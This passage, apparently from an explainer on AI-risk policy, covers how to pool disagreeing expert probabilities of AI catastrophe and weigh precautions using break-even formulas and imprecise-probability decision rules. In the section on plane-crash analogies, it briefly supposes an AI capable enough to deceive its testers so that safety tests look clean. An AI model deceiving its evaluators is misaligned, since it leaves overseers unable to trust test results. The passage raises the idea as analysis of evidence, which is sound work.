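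Christensen argues that people who disagree can't simply call both opinions reasonable and keep their own. In Christensen's example, two doctors have studied the same patient. One is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is only 35% confident. The first doctor can't sensibly say that the evidence supports the colleague's view just as well and then order the treatment anyway. That doctor must either think the colleague has misjudged the evidence or become less confident. The example suits AI policy because there, too, a mistaken opinion mostly harms other people.

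In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, Kelly (2010) objects that the equal weight view ignores what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 10%, and one expert weighs it correctly and says 10%, while another makes a mistake and says 70%. Splitting the difference moves both to 40%, even though the first expert was right about the evidence. If two careless experts said 60% and 80% on the same evidence, 70% would count as reasonable for both, just because they had learned each other's estimates. Kelly argues that a rational person should take account of the original evidence as well as the other person's opinion.

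Kelly seems right that agreement can't turn bad reasoning into good. But the advice is hard to follow, because the expert who made the mistake also believes they weighed the evidence correctly. And a minister who can't follow the technical arguments can rely on little besides the experts' opinions and records.

Weatherson (2013) raises a different difficulty in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. Some philosophers don't accept the equal weight view, so anyone who holds it must become less confident in it when they meet a peer who doesn't. This is awkward for the view as a universal rule, but it doesn't give the friends in the restaurant a reason to insist on their own answers.

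The harder question for AI is who counts as a peer. If one friend had said that everyone's share of a modest meal was $450, Elga would let the other dismiss the answer, because even before doing the sum the second friend would have expected an absurd-looking answer to be wrong. Many sceptics find a 99% chance of AI catastrophe absurd, and many pessimists find 0.01% absurd. But people have checked enough restaurant bills to know that absurd-looking totals are usually mistakes, and nobody has such a record for forecasts of AI catastrophe. Each side finds the other's estimate absurd largely because of reasoning that the other side disputes.

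Elga also thinks that people in broad political or moral disputes seldom regard each other as peers, because they disagree about so many related questions. The same is partly true here, since the two clusters in Field's survey differed on several questions. Sceptics can cite those further disagreements as a reason to trust the pessimists less, but the pessimists can do the same to them, so this gives an outsider no reason to favour either side.

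### Many voices from few sources

*Average probabilities, not log odds* shows that when two experts both say 25%, the right pooled answer depends on how they reached that number. Suppose both started at 50% and each found separate evidence that brought them down to 25%. Each piece of evidence favours "no" by three to one, so together they favour it by nine to one, and the right answer is 10%. If both had started at 10% and separate evidence had raised them to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. If both had reached 25% by reading the same study, the right answer would still be 25%.

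All four pooling rules give 25% in each of these cases. Agreement among experts is therefore much stronger evidence when they worked separately than when they learned from each other.

Statisticians can estimate how much the overlap matters. If n experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation r, averaging them is as good as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent experts. For example, 100 experts with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about nine independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about two, and adding another thousand experts of the same kind would make almost no difference.

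Nobody can measure this correlation for forecasts of AI catastrophe until the outcomes are known, but there are good reasons to think it is high. Many worried researchers have read the same few books and essays and work in the same small community. Many sceptics share a training in engineering, where systems usually do what their builders intend, and some share an employer whose business depends on AI. A panel of 50 from either group may contain only a few independent opinions.

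Adding an expert who would be wrong for different reasons is therefore better than adding one with a slightly better record. For AI, that expert might be an economist who studies how fast companies adopt new machines, or a historian of arms control. They may know less about neural networks, but they are less likely to make the same mistakes as the other experts.

### Two planes with the same risk

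Even a perfectly pooled probability doesn't show how uncertain the underlying risk is, which matters when people take the risk more than once. For example, engineers might know that one type of plane, A, has a 10% chance of crashing on each flight. They might not know the risk for another type, B, which is equally likely to be 0% or 20% per flight, depending on whether the design has a hidden flaw.

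A passenger taking one flight has the same 10% chance of a crash on either plane, because 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 20% is 10%. Over ten flights, the risks differ. The chance that type A makes all ten without a crash is 0.9^10, or 35%. For type B it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8^10, or 55%, because type B will never crash if it has no flaw.

The engineers also learn about type B from safe flights. If the design were flawed, the chance of 20 safe flights in a row would be 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, so such a run makes a flaw very unlikely.

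| Safe flights so far | Risk of next flight, type A | Risk of next flight, type B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.2% |

A crash would be just as informative, because it would prove that type B has the flaw. The risk of a crash on its next flight would rise to 20%, and the airline could ground the fleet.

The minister's 25% resembles type B far more than type A. Suppose one of the five experts is right, each is equally likely to be, and their numbers are estimates of the risk from switching on a particular kind of AI system. If somebody switches one on and nothing terrible happens, the expert at 99% was almost certainly wrong, so the pooled risk of switching on a second system of the same kind drops from 25% to about 6%. If the 25% had been a measured frequency like type A's, the risk would have stayed at 25%.

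For the same reason, multiplying a pooled yearly risk over a century as if it were an accident rate is a mistake. Much of the uncertainty is about how high the true risk is, and each year without a catastrophe is some evidence that it is low.

With real planes, this kind of learning puts fairly few lives at risk. An airline can send up type B with a test pilot and no passengers, and if it crashes, the people on the ground can act on what they learned. This works because most people are not on board. If the first crash killed everyone, nobody would be left to use the information.

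The low risk in the last row of the table applies only after someone has made 20 flights without a crash. Before the first flight, the chance that type B will crash during those 20 is about 49%. People who have survived all 20 can reasonably feel safe on the next, but that would not have justified starting. If everyone is on board, the only evidence that could safely lower the risk beforehand would come from work on the ground that finds the flaw or shows there is none.

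Tests on weaker AI systems are the nearest equivalent of working on the ground. How much they lower the risk depends on whether a flaw in the stronger system would also show up in the weaker one. An expert who thinks it would can become more confident that the stronger system is safe with every safe test. An expert who thinks the danger begins only when a system is capable enough to deceive its testers will learn very little from the same results, so years of safe tests could widen their disagreement.

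A single average hides the disagreement among experts, and some economists have looked for alternatives. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study rules under which society keeps a set of plausible probabilities instead of reducing them to one.

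## Acting on a single probability: expected loss and the break-even point

A government must compare even a perfectly pooled probability of AI catastrophe with the cost of acting before it can decide what to do. The simplest comparison uses expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If a barn worth £200,000 has a 1% chance of burning down each year, the expected loss is £2,000 a year. Sprinklers that halve the chance would reduce the expected loss by £1,000, so a farmer who cares only about average costs should pay up to £1,000 a year for them.

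In general, let p be the probability of the disaster, L the loss, C the cost of a precaution and r the fraction of the risk it removes. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the total is C + (1 − r) × p × L. The second figure is lower when

p > C / (r × L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. For sprinklers costing £1,000 a year, it is 1,000 / (0.5 × 200,000), or 1%. The farmer only needs to know whether the chance of a fire is above 1%.

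### Five experts and three precautions

The five invented experts from the pooling example put the probability of catastrophe at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 99%. Suppose a minister shows them three precautions, each of which would halve the risk.

| Cost as a share of the loss | Break-even probability | Experts whose estimates support it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | Four |
| 1% | 2% | Three |
| 20% | 40% | One |

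If the loss is everyone's death, even the cheapest of the three precautions is expensive. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). At that value, the precautions would cost $1,000, $100,000 and $2 million per person. A safety rule costing $10 per person would break even at a probability of 1 in 500,000 if it halved the risk. If it removed only 1% of the risk, the break-even probability would be 0.01% (1 in 10,000), which is the most sceptical expert's estimate.

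Disagreement about the probability therefore matters only when the break-even point falls between the competing estimates. The experts at 1% and 99% should both support the first precaution, but only the expert at 99% should support the second. Similarly, the choice of pooling rule matters only when the break-even point falls between the rules' results. The four rules gave between 2.5% and 25%, so the first two precautions are worth taking under all four rules and the third under none. A precaution with a break-even point of 10% would be worth taking under the arithmetic mean but not under the other three.

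This is a good reason to work out the break-even point before arguing about the probability, as *High level overview on how to go about estimating p doom* recommends. But the break-even point is only as reliable as the other three numbers in the formula, and for AI all three are weak estimates.

### How much a precaution achieves

A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* thinks most safety research has no measurable effect on the risk, because nobody can study a dangerous technology that doesn't exist yet. If a precaution removes 0.5% of the risk instead of 50%, its break-even point is a hundred times higher. The second precaution in the table would then break even at 200%, so no probability could justify it.

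Jones divides this uncertainty into two questions: how much of the risk spending could ever remove, and how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the main version of the model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Even under these modest assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The optimal spending is so high because a 1% chance of losing a life worth $10 million is an expected loss of $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person.

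Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, letting the risk vary from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. With the other inputs at their main values, the break-even probability is about 0.24% over the decade, and below that even the first dollar isn't worth spending. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave 0.38% by 2100, or about 0.05% a decade if the risk is constant, so someone with that estimate would spend nothing.

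That last result depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish. Jones assumes that the first billion dollars removes only slightly more risk than the second. If a few cheap measures would remove a lot of risk, they could be worth funding at a much lower probability, even if a huge programme wasn't.

### Harm that a precaution may cause

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), lists ways a pause in AI development could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes. Computer hardware might keep improving, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. Enforcing the pause might also require a government with dangerous powers over its citizens.

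If a precaution adds a new risk h of a loss as large as L, the break-even point rises to (C/L + h) / r. For the second precaution in the table, an added risk of 2% would raise the break-even point from 2% to 6%, and the expert whose estimate is 5% would go from supporting the precaution to opposing it.

If restricting AI development would increase the risk of extinction, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, r is negative and no probability can justify the restriction. The expert who estimates a 20% probability should then oppose it more strongly than the expert who estimates 1%. Some arguments that appear to be about the probability of catastrophe are really about whether restriction would raise or lower the risk, and a better estimate of the probability wouldn't settle them.

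### Benefits forgone

C should include any benefits of AI that a precaution would delay. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and people kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. If p is the probability that launching superintelligence causes immediate extinction, launching it at once gives a longer life expectancy than never launching it when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below 97%.

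The 97% limit comes from comparing average lifespans under those assumptions. Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting that much risk, and most people would refuse a 97% chance of dying now for a 3% chance of living for centuries. The calculation also leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the harm from a delay is more relevant. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, roughly 0.8% of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence would have saved all of them, and the only alternative to launching it now is to wait a year. The delay would then lose 0.8% as many lives as extinction. Waiting would break even at an extinction risk of about 1.6% if the extra year of safety work halved that risk, or about 8% if it cut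 the risk by a tenth. These figures probably overstate the harm from waiting, because even a very capable AI would need time to develop cures and get them to patients.

Bostrom's models, which allow for safety improving over time, mostly recommend short delays. In many of them, the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The dispute is partly about whose interests count, since Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist.

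### How to value the loss

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates a break-even probability of extinction for building transformative AI, defined as AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. An imaginary planner decides for all of humanity and discounts future wellbeing by 3% a year. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without transformative AI and by 30% a year with it, but building it carries some chance that everyone dies at the start. In the main version of the model, the planner builds the AI only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%.

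The answer depends enormously on how much people gain from being richer.

| How wellbeing rises with consumption | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same amount | 45% |
| It approaches a ceiling (main version) | 0.28% |
| It approaches a ceiling faster | 0.001% |

When wellbeing has a ceiling, people who are already near it would gain little from growth but still lose everything in an extinction. How near they are depends on the assumed minimum needed to survive. The published results correspond to people consuming 47,000 times that minimum, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could live on $1 a year. That person would already have 99.5% of the wellbeing that consumption can provide. If the minimum were $1,000 a year, the figure would be about 85%, and the same formula would put the limit on acceptable extinction risk at about 9%. Of the five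 experts, four would oppose building the AI if the limit is 0.28%, but only two if it is 9%.

The difference between 0.28% and Bostrom's 97% comes mainly from the assumed benefits of success, which are more consumption for Growiec and Prettner's planner and centuries of extra life for Bostrom's patients. Growiec and Prettner accept that AI able to cure diseases would make the gamble more attractive, but leave this out of their main results.

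Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even if each doubling of consumption adds the same wellbeing, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In an economy growing by 30% a year, that would put people only about seven years behind where they would have been. A serious problem is that the calculation assumes the money removes the whole risk. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but their model supports that only if somebody knows how to spend the money effectively, a question Jones tries to include in his model.

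Both results hold without counting enormous numbers of future people. In his main calculation, Jones values only people alive now. Adding one future generation of the same size, with each life valued twice as highly because none of it has been lived yet, raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

### "Big bang, low bar"

Under the break-even formula, a larger loss justifies a given precaution at a lower probability. Huw Price sums this up as "big bang, low bar", meaning that a more disastrous failure has to be less probable before people can safely ignore it.

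Price therefore argues that someone who wants to set aside warnings of extinction from AI needs a much stronger case than someone who wants to take them seriously. It isn't enough to think the warnings are probably wrong. In the same way, an emergency room keeps in many patients with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is the worse mistake. A criminal court errs the other way, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

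The principle is sound, but the slogan leaves out the downsides of the response. The probability needed to justify a response depends on those downsides as well as on the severity of the catastrophe. Studying a danger and listening to the people who warn of it have few downsides, so a very small probability is enough. A response that halves the risk but does a fifth as much damage as the catastrophe needs a probability of at least 40%.

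Price also proposes the airline accident rate, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the human species. The most sceptical of the five experts puts the risk a thousand times higher. However, the accident rate shows what airlines have achieved and doesn't account for AI's possible benefits. It is better support for demanding very strong evidence of safety than for any particular limit on the risk.

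### Pascal's wager

The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in some arguments about AI. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss because it rules out all future lives, preventing it should always be everyone's top priority, however unlikely extinction is.

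A large expected loss doesn't always give you a reason to act. Suppose a stranger says that a quadrillion people will die unless you move a garden gnome, and you give this a probability of one in a trillion. The expected loss is a thousand lives, but almost nobody would move the gnome, and they would be right not to. You have no more evidence that moving it would save those people than that it would kill them, so you can't tell whether r is positive or negative.

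The probability at which this objection begins to apply is harder to identify. It doesn't apply at 1% or 0.1%, because people routinely take precautions against risks of that size. About one in 985 homes in England has a fire each year, and people don't regard buying a smoke alarm as a Pascal's wager. Even the expert's 0.01% estimate implies an expected loss of 800,000 lives among the 8 billion people alive today. The expected loss falls below one life only when the probability is less than 1 in 8 billion. Anyone who argues for great sacrifices at probabilities that low must be counting vast numbers of future lives.

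An estimate can lose most of its meaning well before that point. Somebody who says "one in a million" may only mean that they can't rule the danger out, and they would say the same about countless other imagined dangers. The objection has force against any estimate that means only this, whatever its size. A better test than a fixed cut-off is whether there is evidence for this particular danger and evidence that the proposed precaution would reduce it.

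Narayanan and Kapoor therefore object to acting on a 1% estimate because it is unreliable, not because it is small. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* similarly distinguishes people who are confident that the risk is negligible from people who would ignore it even if it weren't. People in the first group have to defend their low estimate, and those in the second have to explain why they wouldn't act on a higher one.

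### Who has to justify what

An expected-loss calculation treats a restriction as one more loss to weigh. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government owes its citizens reasons they can accept, so they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. In their view, a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They give the example of restrictions on releasing AI models openly, which would take something valuable from the people and companies who benefit from these models to guard against a future danger that many of them reasonably doubt.

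One reply is that doing nothing also imposes a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. Suppose the owner of a new dam wants to fill the reservoir, and engineers disagree about whether the dam will hold. If the villagers below must prove that it will burst before they can stop the owner, they have to live with the danger because the owner believes the dam is safe. Each side can reasonably reject the other's belief.

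Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a ban certainly takes away freedom, while the flood may never come, and that people should hold the state to a higher standard than a private company. Both points are fair, but the villagers are still at risk. Whatever the government does about the dam, it acts on a belief that somebody reasonably disputes.

A sensible compromise is to demand more justification for more burdensome restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They say that when the stakes of a policy are lower, it matters less whether every reasonable person accepts the forecasts behind it. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary gives up little under a rule that makes developers report serious accidents, but a great deal under a ban on development.

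The break-even formula also covers policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible. If a precaution has other benefits worth B, its break-even probability is (C − B) / (r × L). When B is at least as large as the cost C, this is zero or less, so people can support the precaution whatever they think about the risk from AI. Protecting hospital computers from attack might qualify, because it would also stop ordinary criminals.

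### The value of waiting

A government can often wait for more information before deciding whether to act. Suppose a country plans to let an AI system run its electricity grid, and a catastrophic failure would cost £100 billion. A backup system would cost £10 billion and halve the chance of such a failure, so its break-even probability is 20%. Engineers think the AI system is equally likely to be safe or to have a hidden flaw. A flawed system would have a 60% chance of failing catastrophically over its lifetime.

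The overall probability is 30%, so if the government has to decide today, it should build the backup. But a year of testing would show whether there is a flaw, and if there isn't one, the government could save the £10 billion.

| Policy | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| Never build the backup | £30 billion |
| Build the backup now | £25 billion |
| Run the system while testing it for a year, then build the backup if there is a flaw | £20 billion if it can't fail in the first year |
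| The same, if a flawed system has a 30% chance of failing in the first year | £26 billion |
| Leave the system off for a year at a cost of £2 billion, test it, then decide | £22 billion |

In the third row, there is a 50% chance of finding a flaw. If one is found, the government pays £10 billion for the backup and still faces a 30% chance of losing £100 billion, so the expected cost is 0.5 × (10 + 30), or £20 billion. Waiting saves £5 billion on average compared with building the backup now. But the catastrophe could happen during the wait, and if a flawed system has more than a 25% chance of failing in the first year, building the backup immediately is better than running the system unprotected while testing it.

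The last row shows that a government can also wait by delaying the technology instead of the precaution. The better choice depends largely on which mistake the government could undo. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay adopting a powerful technology if the harm it might do is irreversible. Restrictions can be hard to undo as well, and Bostrom warns that a pause meant to be brief could turn into a permanent ban.

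Real tests would also be less reliable than the one in this example. Bostrom models tests that usually can't tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk but are better at picking out very dangerous systems. Even these tests improve the expected result, because developers can launch sooner when a system keeps passing and wait longer when it keeps failing. But the tests are worth running only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response.

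## Acting on a range of probabilities

Expected loss helps a government only if it can settle on a probability, or at least on whether the probability is above or below the break-even point. The five invented experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe anywhere from 0.01% to 99%. A minister who doesn't trust any way of pooling those numbers can keep the whole range and look for policies that are reasonable across it. The several rules for choosing such policies differ enormously in how much they allow a precaution to cost.

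### Ellsberg's urns

Much of the work on such rules goes back to a puzzle that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. Two urns each hold 100 red and black balls. One has 50 of each colour, while the other could have any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A player who draws the colour they bet on wins $100. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but whether they bet on red or black, they prefer to draw from the urn with the known mixture.

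No single probability fits these choices. Someone who prefers the known urn for both bets is treating red and black as each less than 50% likely in the unknown urn, but the two chances must add up to 100%. Frank Knight imagined the same comparison forty years earlier and thought people would have to treat the unknown urn as 50:50.

Ellsberg's other version uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests they think red is more likely than black, but the second suggests the opposite. Ellsberg tried these problems on leading economists and statisticians. Some changed their answers when they saw the conflict, but others did not, including Leonard Savage, whose own axioms of rational choice rule out this pair of choices.

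Ellsberg's explanation was ambiguity, which is uncertainty about what the probabilities are. In his account, it depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of the information. Ambiguity can therefore be high even when there is plenty of information, if experts contradict each other, as they do in their estimates of AI catastrophe.

People may dislike ambiguity less than Ellsberg thought. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the share of red balls at which people became indifferent between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds. Most of the behaviour fitted the assumption that the unknown colours were equally likely, and aversion to ambiguity was only a secondary effect. Some economists also suspect that people avoid the bet with unknown odds because whoever offers it might have rigged it. That worry would be sensible when the company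 selling an AI system supplies the estimate of its risk.

### Credal sets

A credal set is the set of all probabilities that the evidence leaves open. For the urn with three colours, every member of the set assigns red a probability of one third, but the probability of black ranges from zero to two thirds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes such a set as a committee whose members each hold one exact opinion. When new evidence arrives, every member updates in the normal way.

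*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) rejects probability ranges but gives an example that makes them attractive. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It would be odd to insist that the chance of the next object being toothpaste is 54% rather than 18% or 91%, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems more natural.

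A range can also distinguish cases that Scott Alexander would give the same number. Someone could assign heads a probability of exactly 50% for a fair coin, and 30% to 70% for a coin with a strong bias in an unknown direction. But a range doesn't remove false precision entirely, because somebody still has to choose its endpoints. If the evidence is too weak to distinguish 5% from 6%, it's probably also too weak to justify ending a range at 99% rather than 98%.

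### One precaution, several rules

Suppose a precaution halves the risk of catastrophe and costs C, measured as a share of the loss the catastrophe would cause. If the probability of catastrophe without the precaution is p, the precaution saves p/2 − C on average. Across the minister's range of 0.01% to 99%, that saving runs from 0.005% − C to 49.5% − C.

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler developed the theory of maxmin expected utility in 1989. Under this rule, people calculate each option's expected result using the least favourable probability in the set, then choose the option with the best result. Here that probability is 99% for both options. The expected loss is 99% of the full loss without the precaution, and 49.5% plus the precaution's cost, C, with it. Under this rule, the minister should therefore take the precaution if C is less than 49.5% of the full loss.

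This rule fits the choices that puzzled Ellsberg. A bet on red is worth $33 on average, while a bet on black could be worth nothing. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth $67, while "red or yellow" could be worth as little as $33. Gilboa and Schmeidler also assume that someone who likes two bets equally will like a mixture of them at least as much. In the urn with unknown proportions of each colour, staking half the money on each colour removes the ambiguity because it guarantees $50.

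Maxmin expected utility differs from the older maximin rule, which compares options only by their worst outcomes, regardless of probability. A precaution that halves the risk still leaves a catastrophe possible, and that catastrophe is slightly worse for someone who has also paid for the precaution. Anyone following maximin would therefore refuse every precaution that didn't eliminate the risk.

Under the minimax regret rule, a decision-maker picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, defines regret as the difference between what a choice achieves and the best achievable result, given how the world really is.

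If the true probability is 0.01%, the minister should have done nothing, and taking the precaution wastes C − 0.005%. If it is 99%, the minister should have acted, and doing nothing loses 49.5% − C. These are the largest regrets on each side, and they are equal when

C − 0.005% = 49.5% − C

which gives C = 24.75%. Below that cost, taking the precaution has the smaller maximum regret.

*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) shows that in a choice between a known status quo and a new policy of uncertain value, minimax regret leads to the same decision as expecting the midpoint of the range. The same is true of the minister's choice. The rule needs no probabilities for the experts' views, but the minister acts as if sure that the risk is 49.5%, which is higher than four of the five experts think.

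The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases, with weights chosen by the decision-maker. With half the weight on the worst case, the limit on cost is again 24.75%. It falls to 9.9% with 20% of the weight on the worst case and rises to 39.6% with 80%. Ellsberg suggested a similar rule that averages a best estimate with the worst case, weighting the estimate by the confidence it deserves. A minister who gave three-quarters of the weight to the experts' arithmetic mean of 25% and the rest to 99% would accept a cost of up to about 22%.

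Maximality is the most permissive of these rules. As defined in *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, it lets you choose any option unless another has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. The minister must take the precaution if it costs less than 0.005% of the loss and must refuse it if it costs more than 49.5%. In between, either choice is allowed.

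The table adds the arithmetic mean for comparison, and shows what happens if the expert at 99% leaves.

| Rule | Highest acceptable cost, all five experts | Without the 99% expert |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | 49.5% | 10% |
| Minimax regret | 24.8% | 5% |
| Hurwicz, with 20% of the weight on the worst case | 9.9% | 2% |
| Arithmetic mean of the experts | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Maximality: must accept below | 0.005% | 0.005% |
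| Maximality: must refuse above | 49.5% | 10% |

If the catastrophe kills everyone, and a life is worth $10 million, the maxmin limit is nearly $5 million per person and the regret limit about $2.5 million. Few people could pay either amount, so in practice both rules would favour any affordable precaution that halved the risk. Even under maximality, the minister would have to accept such a precaution if it cost less than $500 per person.

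### When the most extreme expert decides

The main weakness of maxmin expected utility, as the table shows, is that the minister's limit depends only on the expert at 99%. If the most sceptical expert lowered their estimate from 0.01% to one in a billion, the limit wouldn't change. Minimax regret depends only on the highest and lowest of the five estimates.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) makes a more general version of this criticism. Planners often adopt minimax rules to avoid choosing arbitrary probabilities, but the result may depend on an equally arbitrary choice of a few extreme scenarios. For AI, whoever chose the panel would largely determine the policy.

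A defender can reply that a credal set should contain the probabilities that the evidence leaves open, not every number someone has stated. A minister may have good reason to think the evidence rules out 99%. In a related result, Kurata and Nakamura give conditions for building a society's set of probabilities from its members' beliefs, and these don't require the set to include each member's number. If all five experts hold single probabilities, a set containing only a weighted average of the five would satisfy these conditions.

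Anderson and Zachary describe a middle course of limiting how much weight each scenario can have, then preparing for the worst combination within those limits. Suppose the minister gives every expert between 10% and 30% of the weight. The worst combination assigns 30% each to the experts at 99% and 20%, 20% to the one at 5%, and 10% each to the other two. The pooled risk is then 36.8%, compared with 13.2% under the best combination. Using maxmin on this narrower range lowers the limit on cost from 49.5% to 18.4%. The minister still has to defend the 10% and 30% limits, but no single expert can now determine the answer.

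Minimax regret has its own fault, which is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the precaution costs 30% of the loss. The largest regret is 30% for taking it and 19.5% for doing nothing, so the minister does nothing. Then a campaigner adds a total ban to the options, which would remove the whole risk at a cost of 60%. The largest regret for doing nothing rises to 39%, because doing nothing is that much worse than the ban if the probability is 99%. The largest regret is still 30% for the precaution and is 60% for the ban, so the minister now takes the precaution. Anderson and Zachary warn that companies competing for public contracts could manipulate a decision this way, and lobbyists on either side of the AI debate could do the same.

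### Whether a wide range can guide anyone

Under maximality, a probability range from 0.01% to 99% doesn't determine whether to take a precaution that costs between $500 and $5 million per person. Nearly all the policies people argue about fall in that cost range.

One reply is that if the evidence doesn't favour either choice, the minister has to decide on other grounds, such as fairness or what voters will accept, and should say so rather than present the decision as the result of a probability estimate. That is reasonable, but it means the rule gives the least help in the cases where people most want it.

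A very wide range can also be hard to narrow. If someone's range of probabilities runs from exactly 0 to exactly 100%, no evidence can narrow it, because the range includes both kinds of certainty and evidence can't move someone who is already certain. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Some conclude that nobody should start from complete ignorance, while the statistician Peter Walley thought that people who claim to know nothing should expect to reach no useful conclusions.

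The minister's range stops short of certainty, so evidence can narrow it, though slowly. Suppose a test result is a hundred times as likely when no catastrophe is coming as when one is. That result would lower the top of the range from 99% to about 50%, and the maxmin limit on cost from 49.5% to about 25%. A result a thousand times as likely, as strong as the evidence that Challenger's loss gave about the Shuttle, would lower the top to 9%. But experts would first have to agree on how strongly the result counts against a catastrophe, and many disagree about that too.

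### Turning down a sure gain

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would always have exact probabilities. He imagines offering someone two bets in quick succession on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whether or not it rains.

Someone whose credence in rain runs from 10% to 80% could find either bet unattractive, because bet A has an expected loss of $5 at 80% and bet B has an expected loss of $7.50 at 10%. If having a range makes each bet optional, this person may refuse both and give up a certain $5. A person with an exact probability would never refuse both, because bet A is worth taking below 60% and bet B above 40%.

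A government could make the same mistake by judging policies one at a time. It might refuse to pay for emergency shutdown equipment, which would be worth the money only if AI turned out to be dangerous, and then refuse to invest in AI for hospitals, which would be worth it only if AI were safe. If the gains were larger than the losses, as they are in Elga's bets, doing both would leave the country better off in either case.

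Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. One is for people to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of their range, here 45%, and value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. But then the range has no purpose, because people would be setting an exact price using evidence that was too vague to support an exact belief. Another repair is to let each decision narrow the range, so that refusing bet A makes a person more confident of rain. But people can't learn about the weather from their own choices, such as which coat they put on.

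Chandler, and separately Sahlin and Weirich, replied that not every rule for ranges has this problem. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepted that maxmin expected utility avoids it if people think ahead. Someone holding bet A will also take bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, while bet A alone could have an expected loss. Someone who has refused bet A will also refuse bet B and end with nothing, so a person who foresees these choices takes both bets.

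Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue instead that Elga demands too much of rational people, and that someone with imprecise beliefs can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Even if every rule for acting on ranges had some flaw, people's evidence might still not support exact probabilities. The practical lesson, that a government using ranges should judge its policies as a set, is easier to accept than Elga's conclusion.

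Elga also mentions another odd consequence of maxmin, which is that it can require people to pay to avoid learning something relevant. Suppose you own a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and you can swap it for $40 at any time before you learn the result. A friend knows whether a company you have never heard of made a profit last year. The friend secretly writes the true answer, "profit" or "no profit", on the heads side of the coin and the false one on the tails side.

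Before the toss, the ticket is worth $50 and you should keep it. If you then see "profit" showing, the coin has landed heads only if the company made a profit. If your range for a profit was 10% to 90%, your range for heads is now the same. The ticket's lowest expected value is now $10, so you should swap it for $40. Seeing "no profit" would have the same effect. Looking therefore leaves you with $40 instead of a ticket worth $50, so under maxmin you should pay up to $10 beforehand not to look.

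Something similar could happen with safety tests, because a good result can widen the disagreement among experts. A minister who cared only about the worst case might therefore prefer not to run the tests, but that would be a bad reason to cancel them.

### Worst cases on both sides

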